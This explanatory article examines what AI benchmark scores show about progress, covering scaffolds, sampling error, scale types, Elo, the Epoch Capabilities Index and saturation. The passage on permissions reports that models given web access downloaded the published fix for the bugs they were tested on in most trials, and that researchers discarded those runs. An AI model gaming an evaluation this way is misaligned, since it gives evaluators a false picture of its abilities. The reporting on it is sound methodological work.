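# Benchmark Scores and Demonstrations as Evidence of AI Progress

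## What a benchmark score reports

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, contain from a few dozen to several thousand tasks. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model completed, and developers publish these scores when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 launch announcement, reported that the new model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Many readers treat such scores as measures of how fast AI is advancing. How well the scores support that interpretation depends first on how they are produced.

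### The parts of a benchmark

GPQA Diamond is a simple example of a benchmark. It has 198 items, each a graduate-level multiple-choice science question with four options. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, an item qualified only if expert validators answered it correctly and at most one in three non-experts did. A model gets one mark for each answer that matches the answer key and zero otherwise, and its score is the average mark.

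When a task has no single correct letter as its answer, an automatic check replaces the answer key. In Terminal-Bench, a model uses a computer's command line to do tasks such as repairing a program, and test scripts then check the result. These checks can be faulty. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists fixes to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, some needed because the instructions did not match the tests.

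The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that gives a model tools, prompts and repeated turns during a test. For GPQA Diamond it is little more than a prompt, while for a programming task it includes tools for reading and editing files and rules for trimming a long history. Time limits and computing power also affect scores. Terminal-Bench recalibrated its time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0 because agents were hitting them.

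A score is easier to interpret alongside the chance level and a human baseline. The chance level is the score expected from blind guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options and close to zero on tasks that require working software. The human baseline is the score of people who attempt the same items under stated conditions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* quotes 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts who could search the web. The expert figure probably describes the larger GPQA collection from which the 198 Diamond questions come, since the Diamond set contains only questions that expert validators got right. The meaning of "above human level" depends on such details, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, asks developers to state the number of participants and their qualifications,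 recruitment and resources.

### One item, from prompt to percentage

Vals AI prints in full a question about two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The model has to pick the energy difference that would let an observer tell them apart: (A) 10⁻⁸, (B) 10⁻⁹, (C) 10⁻⁴ or (D) 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. The energy of a short-lived state is uncertain by roughly the reduced Planck constant (6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds) divided by the lifetime, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the first state and 7 × 10⁻⁸ for the second. The correct answer is C, the only option larger than these uncertainties.

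The model is prompted to reason step by step and to finish with a set sentence naming one letter. A short program searches the response for that sentence and compares the letter with the answer key. If they match, the model gets one mark, which is 1/198 of the total, or about half a percentage point. A model that gets 186 items right scores 93.9%, which is rounded to 94% in the headline.

Only the final answer is graded, so a lucky guess counts as much as a derivation, and a sound derivation counts as a failure if it ends in the wrong format. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, recorded averages of 13% to 15% for three older models on GPQA Diamond, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because their answers were in the wrong format. Guessing raises scores. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score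 is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 94% then corresponds to knowing 92% of the answers, and a score of 40% to knowing only 20%.

### Why one model has several scores

Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and their vendors offer settings for how much. Artificial Analysis' *Release Comparison Tool* shows what this thinking budget does to an index that combines nine benchmarks:

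| Effort setting | Claude Fable 5.2: score (cost per task) | GPT-6.2 Astra: score (cost per task) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54 ($3.10) | 46 ($0.66) |
| Medium | 56 ($3.80) | 57 ($1.62) |
| High | 62 ($9.08) | 60 ($2.07) |
| Extra high | 62 ($14.83) | 62 ($2.52) |
| Maximum | 65 ($26.54) | 62 ($4.00) |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads by three points at maximum effort, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads by one at medium. Across effort settings, Claude Fable 5.2's score varies by 11 points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 16, which is more than any gap between the two models at the same setting. Higher effort also takes longer, with Claude Fable 5.2 needing 5.6 minutes per task at the low setting and 41.6 at the maximum.

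The scaffold can matter as much, though the evidence conflicts on how large its effect is. On the official leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 78.2% in the benchmark's standard one. Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Anthropic's scaffold and 80.4% in the standard one. So GPT-5.5 leads by 0.3 points when each model runs in its own company's scaffold, but Claude Fable 5 leads by 2.2 points when both run in the standard one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper from May 2026, collects larger gaps. For example, it lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% or 55.4% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, depending on the scaffold.

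The largest effect in a controlled test comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as web research. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; if they count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The weakest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, and Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the result does not carry over directly to models as people now use them.

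Two studies from October 2026 found much smaller differences between scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on 642 programming tasks, running each model in three scaffolds. Only one of the six pairwise comparisons showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points, although Kimi K3 used twice as much text per solved task in one scaffold as in another. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) also reran the same model in the same scaffold with nothing changed, a control that earlier comparisons had lacked. On 45 hard software repairs, a plain rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the tasks, the same as a change of scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 in three runs of one scaffold, and 37 and 38 in single runs of two others.

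Much of the published scaffold effects may therefore be ordinary variation between runs, but some are real. Liu and Han found one scaffold 8 to 9 points behind on Qwen3.8-27B, where it failed to continue responses that had hit a length limit, and 14 points ahead of a rival on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The effect of the scaffold also depends on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree in ranking the same models, and found values from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on another benchmark, with wide margins of error. It is safest to treat an agent's score as a result for the model and scaffold together.

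Permissions can matter more than either. When Liu and Han first left web access on, the models downloaded the published fix for the fault they were supposed to repair in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and turned web access off.

### One attempt or the best of several

A one-attempt score, written pass@1, is the share of items that a model gets right on a single try. Testers often repeat the tries to get a steadier estimate. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, for example, puts each of the 198 questions to a model five times and averages the 990 marks. A best-of-several score, pass@k, is the share of items that a model gets right at least once in k tries.

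The gap between a model's single-run score and its best-of-five score depends on how consistent the model is. If a model has a 60% chance on every item, independently each time, its best-of-five score is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. If it always solves the same 60% of items and never the others, its best-of-five score stays at 60%. Real models fall in between. In Liu and Han's median case, 13% of tasks change outcome between two identical runs, so counting a success in either run raises the score 6.5 points above the average of the two.

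A best-of-several score fairly represents use where an easy check can pick out the good attempt, as a test suite can for some software. On GPQA Diamond, only the answer key can do that, and a user with a real question has no key. A majority vote, which submits the most common of several answers, needs no key and can also raise a score. Epoch AI compared eight developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs and found no evidence that the developers had inflated their scores this way.

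### Sampling error

A different 198 questions of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions and asks how far the score is likely to lie from the average over the whole pool. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n the number of items. For 94% on 198 items this is √(0.94 × 0.06/198) = 0.017, or 1.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 90.7% to 97.3%.

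Suppose a rival scores 92%, two points lower. Its standard error is 1.9 points, and the standard error of the gap, the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, is about 2.6 points. The two-point lead, which amounts to four questions out of 198, is smaller than the standard error of the gap. A better method compares the models question by question, because much of the luck in the choice of questions affects both alike. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that leading models' scores on individual questions correlate at between 0.3 and 0.7 on popular benchmarks. Even at 0.7, the standard error of the gap is 1.4 points, so a two-point lead is still not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

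Such leads are common on leaderboards. In September 2026 the top 17 models on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond table scored between 92.4% and 95.5%. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because it is saturated, meaning that the best scores are too close to the ceiling to separate. On Artificial Analysis' list, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% at its second-highest effort setting and 96.1% at the highest, a difference of less than half a question. Scores on smaller benchmarks are noisier. In Artificial Analysis' results for *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is first with 67.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra is third with 64.1%. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so that lead amounts to two tasks, and the standard error of a single run at this level is nearly six points.

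Repeated runs average out the randomness in a model's answers, but they don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's worked example, a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a true difference of three points four times out of five.

Printed error bars can also understate the uncertainty in a score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the standard method usually makes them too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case of a perfect score, the formula above gives an error of zero. Many charts also draw bars of one standard error, which cover the true value only about 68% of the time, as *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out.

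### Three questions that readers bring to a score

Someone who sees a new score usually wants to know which model is better, how much better it is, and what it can now do. The score is best suited to showing which model is better, provided both models answered the same items under the same conditions and the gap is much larger than the error. On Vals AI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol's 95.2% and Claude Sonnet 5's 88.9% meet these conditions, so GPT-5.6 Sol is the better model, at least for questions of this type.

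Measuring how much better one model is than another is harder than ranking them, because a percentage point counts test items and doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* accepts scores for loosely ranking models and tracking milestones, but calls the units of most benchmarks "quite squishy". Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, similarly says that Humanity's Last Exam is plainly harder than MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, but that nobody can easily say by how much.

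A benchmark score is narrow evidence of what a model can now do. It shows the share of the benchmark's items that the model completed with a particular scaffold and budget. Whether the model would show the same ability in a laboratory or an office is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

Researchers and companies also convey progress in three ways that are more concrete than a score. The first is to use human working time, as METR, a research group in Berkeley, does when it rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. The second is to show outputs side by side. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) does this with pictures that eight successive versions of the image generator Midjourney made from one description of Harry Potter. The third is to showcase a particular achievement,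 as OpenAI did when it said, in the same announcement as its near-perfect scores, that GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

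## Why equal gains in points are not equal gains in ability

Percentage points on a benchmark measure how many more items a model gets right, not how much its ability has grown. A model whose score rises from 40% to 50% and later from 50% to 60% may not have improved by the same amount each time. Claims that AI progress is speeding up, slowing down or halfway to some goal all compare the sizes of gains, so they need a scale on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability.

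### Ordinal and interval scales

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined the scale types that researchers still use. An ordinal scale only ranks things, and Stevens's classic example is the hardness of minerals. On the ten-point hardness scale, diamond has 10, corundum 9 and topaz 8, but the difference in hardness between diamond and corundum is much larger than that between corundum and topaz. The numbers show only which mineral scratches which, so any other increasing series would work equally well.

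On an interval scale, equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the thing measured. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. The two rises are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86, because a conversion of the form x′ = ax + b keeps equal differences equal. The Celsius zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so one length can be twice another.

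Stevens also gave a quick test, which is to square or cube a scale's values. If the scale still serves its purpose, it is not an interval scale. If three models score 40%, 60% and 80%, squaring the fractions gives 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64, which keeps the ranking but changes the gaps from 0.20 and 0.20 to 0.20 and 0.28. If the scores are evidence only of which model is more able, they don't show which pair of gaps is correct.

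As a count of items, a benchmark score is a ratio scale, since 60% is twice as many items as 30%. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that the trouble begins when readers want to know about the underlying skill, such as software engineering. Statisticians have also disputed Stevens's scheme itself. Velleman and Wilkinson objected in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that it neglects both early criticisms and decades of later work in data analysis. Stevens was less rigid than some of his followers. He allowed that averaging ordinal data often leads to useful results, but warned that the error grows as the steps become more unequal. How much this matters for AI benchmarks therefore depends largely on how unequal their steps are.

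### How the mix of items sets the shape of the curve

The fullest statement of the problem for AI is *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, which Lizka Vaintrob posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 6 February 2026. The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers choose a benchmark's tasks and their weights largely by judgement. No accepted principle settles how many easy, middling and hard ones to include.
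2. These choices determine how many points a given gain in ability earns at each level. If many tasks have about the same difficulty, scores shoot up when models reach that level and crawl before and after.
3. The size of a gain in points, or the shape of a curve of scores over time, is informative about ability only if points are proportional to ability.

A steep slope, a sudden jump or a score of 50% therefore doesn't correspond to a definite amount of ability, and there is no firm basis for extending the trend line into the future.

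A simple model shows how strong the effect in the second step can be. Suppose that the chance of success on an item is

1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

so that a model has a 50% chance when its ability equals the item's difficulty. The table gives the expected scores of six successive models, each exactly one unit abler than the last, on three tests.

| Ability | All items at difficulty 0.5 | All items at difficulty 4 | Half of each |
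|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 2% | 20% |
| 1 | 62% | 5% | 33% |
| 2 | 82% | 12% | 47% |
| 3 | 92% | 27% | 60% |
| 4 | 97% | 50% | 74% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 86% |

Each column shows scores for the same models. On the easy test, raising ability from 0 to 1 adds 24 points, and raising it from 3 to 4 adds 5. On the hard test, the same two steps add 3 and 23 points. An observer with only the easy test would conclude that progress was slowing almost to a stop, while an observer with only the hard test would see it speeding up for most of the period. On the mixed test, scores rise in an almost straight line, by about 13 points per model.

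Vaintrob admits to not knowing how badly real benchmarks stretch and compress progress. Jumps and plateaus on different benchmarks don't seem to happen at the same time, which Vaintrob offers as an informal sign of distortion. But this would also happen if models improved at different skills in different months.

### The example of FrontierMath

Vaintrob applies the argument to FrontierMath, describing it as 300 problems, each with a difficulty level. The best models now solve nearly all of them, but the example is about models with lower scores. A model that solves half of the problems is not halfway to automating mathematics. Suppose a new model then gains 20 percentage points, or 60 problems. A better training method may have improved its mathematical ability in general. Or the 60 problems may be similar, all requiring one skill that earlier models lacked. The score is the same in both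 cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to look at the problems, which means using the benchmark as a collection of test cases instead of relying on its percentage.

Even the ranking of two models can depend on the mix of problems in the test. FrontierMath later added a harder Tier 4 to Tiers 1 to 3. Vaintrob describes a case in which system A solves about 40% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 20% of Tier 4, while system B solves 60% and 5%. If the tiers are pooled, B leads if Tier 4 supplies less than 57% of the problems and A leads if it supplies more, and neither mix is more natural than the other.

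Difficulty labels don't remove the problem, because they reflect what is hard for people. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, whom Vaintrob quotes, suspects that many FrontierMath problems can be solved by applying advanced techniques in a fairly straightforward way. Most people don't know these techniques, so they find such problems impossible. A model that has learned them from the literature may solve these problems easily, but still fail a lower-tier problem that needs an unfamiliar idea.

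### Log-odds and the last few points

If the formula above is right, a change of units repairs the scale. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

so one extra unit of ability adds exactly 1 to the log-odds on every item, whatever its difficulty. The gains of 24, 3 and 5 points in the table are all the same gain in these units.

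A gain near the ceiling also raises the log-odds more than an equal gain in the middle of the scale. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the errors, from 10% to 5%. The odds of a correct answer go from 9:1 to 19:1, which adds 0.75 to the log-odds. A rise from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of the errors and adds 0.20 to the log-odds, just over a quarter as much.

The value of a five-point gain depends on how the model is used. Raising a success rate from 50% to 55% prevents 50 failures in every 1,000 tasks, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%. A company that pays a fixed price to repair each failure therefore saves the same amount from either gain. A company that wants to run the model unattended for long stretches benefits much more from the rise to 95%, which moves the first failure, on average, from the 10th task to the 20th. The rise to 55% moves it only from the 2nd task to between the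 2nd and the 3rd.

Converting a benchmark's total score to log-odds works only if all its items are about equally hard. On the mixed test in the table, the log-odds of the total score rise by varying amounts between 0.5 and 0.8 from each model to the next, instead of by 1. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, so a proper correction also has to estimate the items' difficulties.

### When the scoring rule creates a jump

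The scoring rule can distort a progress curve as much as the choice of items can. Suppose a model attempts a ten-step task and has the same probability of getting each step right, independently of the others. If it gets credit only when every step is right, its expected score is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power. Accuracy of 90% per step gives a score of 35%, 95% gives 60% and 99% gives 90%. The rise from 90% to 99% per step therefore adds 55 points, whereas it would add only nine if each correct step earned partial credit. At lower accuracies, the all-or-nothing rule hides progress. When a model improves from 50% to 70% per step, its score on whole tasks rises only from 0.1% to 3%.

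This arithmetic was central to a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored near chance and larger ones scored well above it. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. They also noted that counting only exact matches as correct might hide gradual improvement.

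Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made that suspicion the main explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). When they scored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by how far each was from the correct string, instead of as right or wrong, the sharp jump in scores became a smooth rise. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities recorded on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first.

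Later work supported part of the original claim. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), plotted results against how well each model predicted text instead of its size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a threshold and then improved, even under continuous scoring rules. Scoring rules therefore account for many of the reported jumps, but probably not all.

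A jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still matter in practice. Someone who needs a payment to reach the right account gets no benefit from nine correct steps out of ten, so the rise from 35% to 90% is the relevant one for them. But the jump doesn't show that something equally abrupt happened inside the model, and a score stuck near zero may still rise.

### Elo ratings

One popular alternative to percentages avoids the choice of items by comparing models with each other. On Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, each model gets a rating in the style of Elo, the system that chess federations use. The difference between two ratings has a fixed meaning. Model A's expected win rate against model B is

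1/(1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

which is the same S-shaped curve as before with different units. The odds of winning are 10 raised to the power of the gap divided by 400, so a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% win rate.

In March 2026 the best models of the top four companies were within 22 points of each other. A 22-point lead gives odds of 10^(22/400), or about 1.135 to 1, so the leader should win about 53 of every 100 votes against the fourth-placed company's model. Most users would struggle to notice this difference, although four-digit ratings can make it look like a clear ranking.

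Unlike a gap in percentage points, a gap of 100 Elo points means the same thing anywhere on the scale. It implies a 64% win rate, provided the model behind the ratings fits the votes. But the scale measures how often a model wins votes, and Lewis argues that this seldom translates into an amount of skill. Suppose a pupil's chance of outscoring a classmate on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. The log-odds rise by one unit each time, but we wouldn't infer that the pupil's maths improved by equal amounts. The same is true even in chess, where the aim is to win. The best programs would never lose to a person, however many games they played, largely because they don't blunder, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess.

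A win rate also doesn't show how much better the winning answers are. A model could reach 53% by being slightly better on every kind of prompt, or by being far better on a few kinds and equal on the rest.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Item response theory is a statistical model that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items on one scale. It treats each item rather like an opponent in an Elo system, so a success against a hard item counts for more than one against an easy item. Examiners use it to compare candidates who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to AI, where old models rarely take new benchmarks and new models rarely take old ones. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* keeps up to date.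 Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

The slope describes how quickly scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. It is steep when the items are all about equally hard and shallow when their difficulty varies widely.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks to each other. For example, an old test might have a difficulty of 0 and a new test an unknown difficulty, both with a slope of 1. An early model, tested only on the old test, scores 50%, so its capability is 0. A middle model scores 88% on the old test, so its capability is 2. It scores 12% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must be about 4. A recent model, tested only on the new test, scores 50%, so its capability is 4. The method therefore places the recent model four units above the early one,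 even though they have no test in common.

With real data the links conflict, so a computer program finds the best overall fit. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since those provide weak links. The program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusts them together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Because adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty would fit the data equally well, they fixed WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. Epoch AI has since changed the fitting procedure. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry writes that the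 newer version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

One unit on the 2025 scale is one unit of log-odds on WinoGrande. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.81, should score about 86% on that benchmark, and GPT-5, at 2.65, about 93%. Such small decimals are awkward to use, so the public index (ECI) rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models. In a table Epoch AI published with these anchors, o3 has 147 (range 144 to 149) and Gemini 3 Pro has 154 (range 152 to 158).

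### What the index found about acceleration

A common scale lets researchers test whether progress has sped up, which no single benchmark lasts long enough to show. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the scores of models that were the best at their release. The frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before the bend, in April 2024, and by 0.69 units a year afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. That was just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration. When they ran the same procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. On its own, this evidence is at best suggestive of a real change of pace in 2024.

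The case for acceleration became stronger in April 2026, when Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later data on four measures. A single straight line predicted poorly on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index built from individual mathematics questions. The best fit on these three used one line for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and another for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, an index from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results, so the speed-up may be smaller for other kinds of work.

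The frontier line also combines companies with different histories. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 bend appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which roughly doubled their pace of improvement in late 2025. The data for individual companies are sparse, but if the observation holds, the 2025 bend may come from Anthropic adopting the same training methods later. Readers who add it to the 2024 bend would then be counting one cause twice.

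### Objections to composite indexes

Vaintrob doubts that combining dozens of benchmarks averages their distortions away, because benchmarks are far from independent. Twenty benchmarks that all show the same trend may provide about as much evidence as three. The same overlap also makes a single index of capability workable. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why IQ has some predictive value, and models behave similarly. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the scores that Ho and colleagues predicted from one capability number explained on average 81% of the variation in actual scores. Overlap therefore helps in ranking models, but it leaves little independent evidence about the timing or size of any change in the pace of progress.

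The choice of tests creates a more serious difficulty. Designers want benchmarks that distinguish between current models, so they build them around skills those models are just learning. Lewis notes that reasoning models arrived in 2024 together with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If an index adds more tests of a skill that companies have just learned to train, its measure of general capability shifts towards that skill, and progress appears to accelerate. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. METR's time horizons combine easier and harder task sets in a similar way, so the agreement between the two measures may come from a shared flaw. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive.

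WeirdML's results don't settle whether Lewis is right. If Lewis is right, WeirdML should show no bend, because it is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope, and no bend appears. But Epoch AI offers a different explanation, which is that WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a bend.

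In principle, statistics can distinguish faster-improving models from steeper benchmarks, but only on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and slope. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% then represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%, whether the test consists of chess puzzles or science questions. Lewis sees no good reason to expect benchmarks to share a curve, and without that assumption the data determine only the order of the models. IQ has the same limitation. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because psychologists define the scale that way. But IQ is based on hundreds of items and thousands of people, whereas the ECI is based on around 50 benchmarks and 200 models, with many scores missing. Lewis still expects the broad picture to hold under a different curve,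 and guessed in the discussion under the post that the 2024 acceleration would too.

Checks against other indexes support the ECI's ranking of models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with an index built from a different set of benchmarks and reports a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. The frontier grew by 1.16 standard deviations a year on the ECI and by 1.24 on the other index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, replaced the ECI with Artificial Analysis' index, and the results for its first two hypotheses kept their direction. This agreement is weaker evidence about the distances between scores, because a correlation can be high even when information about distances is lost. When Lewis replaced every ECI score with the model's rank, which discards that information, the ranks still correlated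 at about 0.97 with the original scores.

Another objection is that the scores have no everyday meaning. GPT-5 scored about 2.7 on one version of the scale and 150 on the next, and neither figure indicates what it can do. Ho and colleagues concede this but suggest two ways to interpret the scores. People who have used both GPT-4 and GPT-5 can compare other gaps with the gap between those two. The small reasoning model o1-mini, for example, was ahead of GPT-4 by half that gap. Scores can also be roughly converted into hours of human work, because they explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues call both interpretations fairly speculative. The first also doesn't help with the models people most want to know about, since nobody has used a system that is twice the GPT-4 to GPT-5 gap beyond the current best.

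A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. The *ADELE technical blog* objects more generally that one to three underlying capabilities can't explain why language models are brilliant at some tasks and poor at similar ones. It proposes defining a moderate set of basic abilities in advance and rating models on each. This gives a fuller profile but loses the single line that makes an index attractive for following progress over time.

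### Prediction error as a scale

Developers have another candidate measure, pretraining loss, whose units don't depend on anyone's choice of exam questions. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss is its average error on text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this figure for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithmic form of the measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

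The ECI bends in April 2024 and the loss curve almost two years later, and the bends differ greatly in size. This is partly because loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December and called the measure an excellent research tool, but warned against relying on it alone to limit development. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. The same report says Kaplan also warned that a company could change its training so that the loss looked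 worse while the model remained just as capable.

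## When a benchmark stops telling models apart

As the best models approach a benchmark's maximum score, their results eventually stop showing which model is better. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, though they also use the word for several other situations.

### What counts as saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top-performing models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level that seems attainable. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark is stagnated, and a later advance may separate the models' scores again. In conference slides with the same title, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough can end.

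A benchmark can stop telling models apart whether or not they have reached human level. Models' scores can cluster far below the human baseline, or they can all exceed it and still differ clearly. If scores converge near the ceiling of a valid test that covers the task well, the models may have mastered the task. But scores can also converge there because the test has too few items, or too few hard ones, to reveal the models' remaining weaknesses.

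Companies use the word "saturate" more loosely. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4 with 98%. The software company Vellum lists the scores behind that statement as 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. These percentages match 40, 36 and 30 of the tier's 41 private problems. The gap between Astra and Opus 5 is more than three standard errors, so the test still separated some of the leading models, although it could measure almost no further improvement in Astra.

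The scaffold also affects whether a benchmark looks saturated. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but it did so only with a custom adapter. With the benchmark's standard harness, it scored 62.7%, as Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues turn the first condition into a number between 0 and 1. They take the best score on a leaderboard, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and calculate the standard error of the gap between them:

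SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

Here m is an "effective" number of items, which by default is the square root of the real number. They divide the gap by this standard error, square the result, negate it and exponentiate:

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

Identical scores give an index of 1, and the index falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Values of 0.7 or above count as high saturation, and values of 0.9 or above count as very high.

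Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a benchmark of 10,000 items. The effective number of items is 100, so the standard error is √(0.0736/100 + 0.09/100), or about 0.040. The gap of 0.02 is 0.49 standard errors, so the saturation index is exp(−0.49²), or about 0.78, which counts as high. If the formula used all 10,000 items, the standard error would be 0.0040, the gap would be 4.9 standard errors, and the index would be practically zero.

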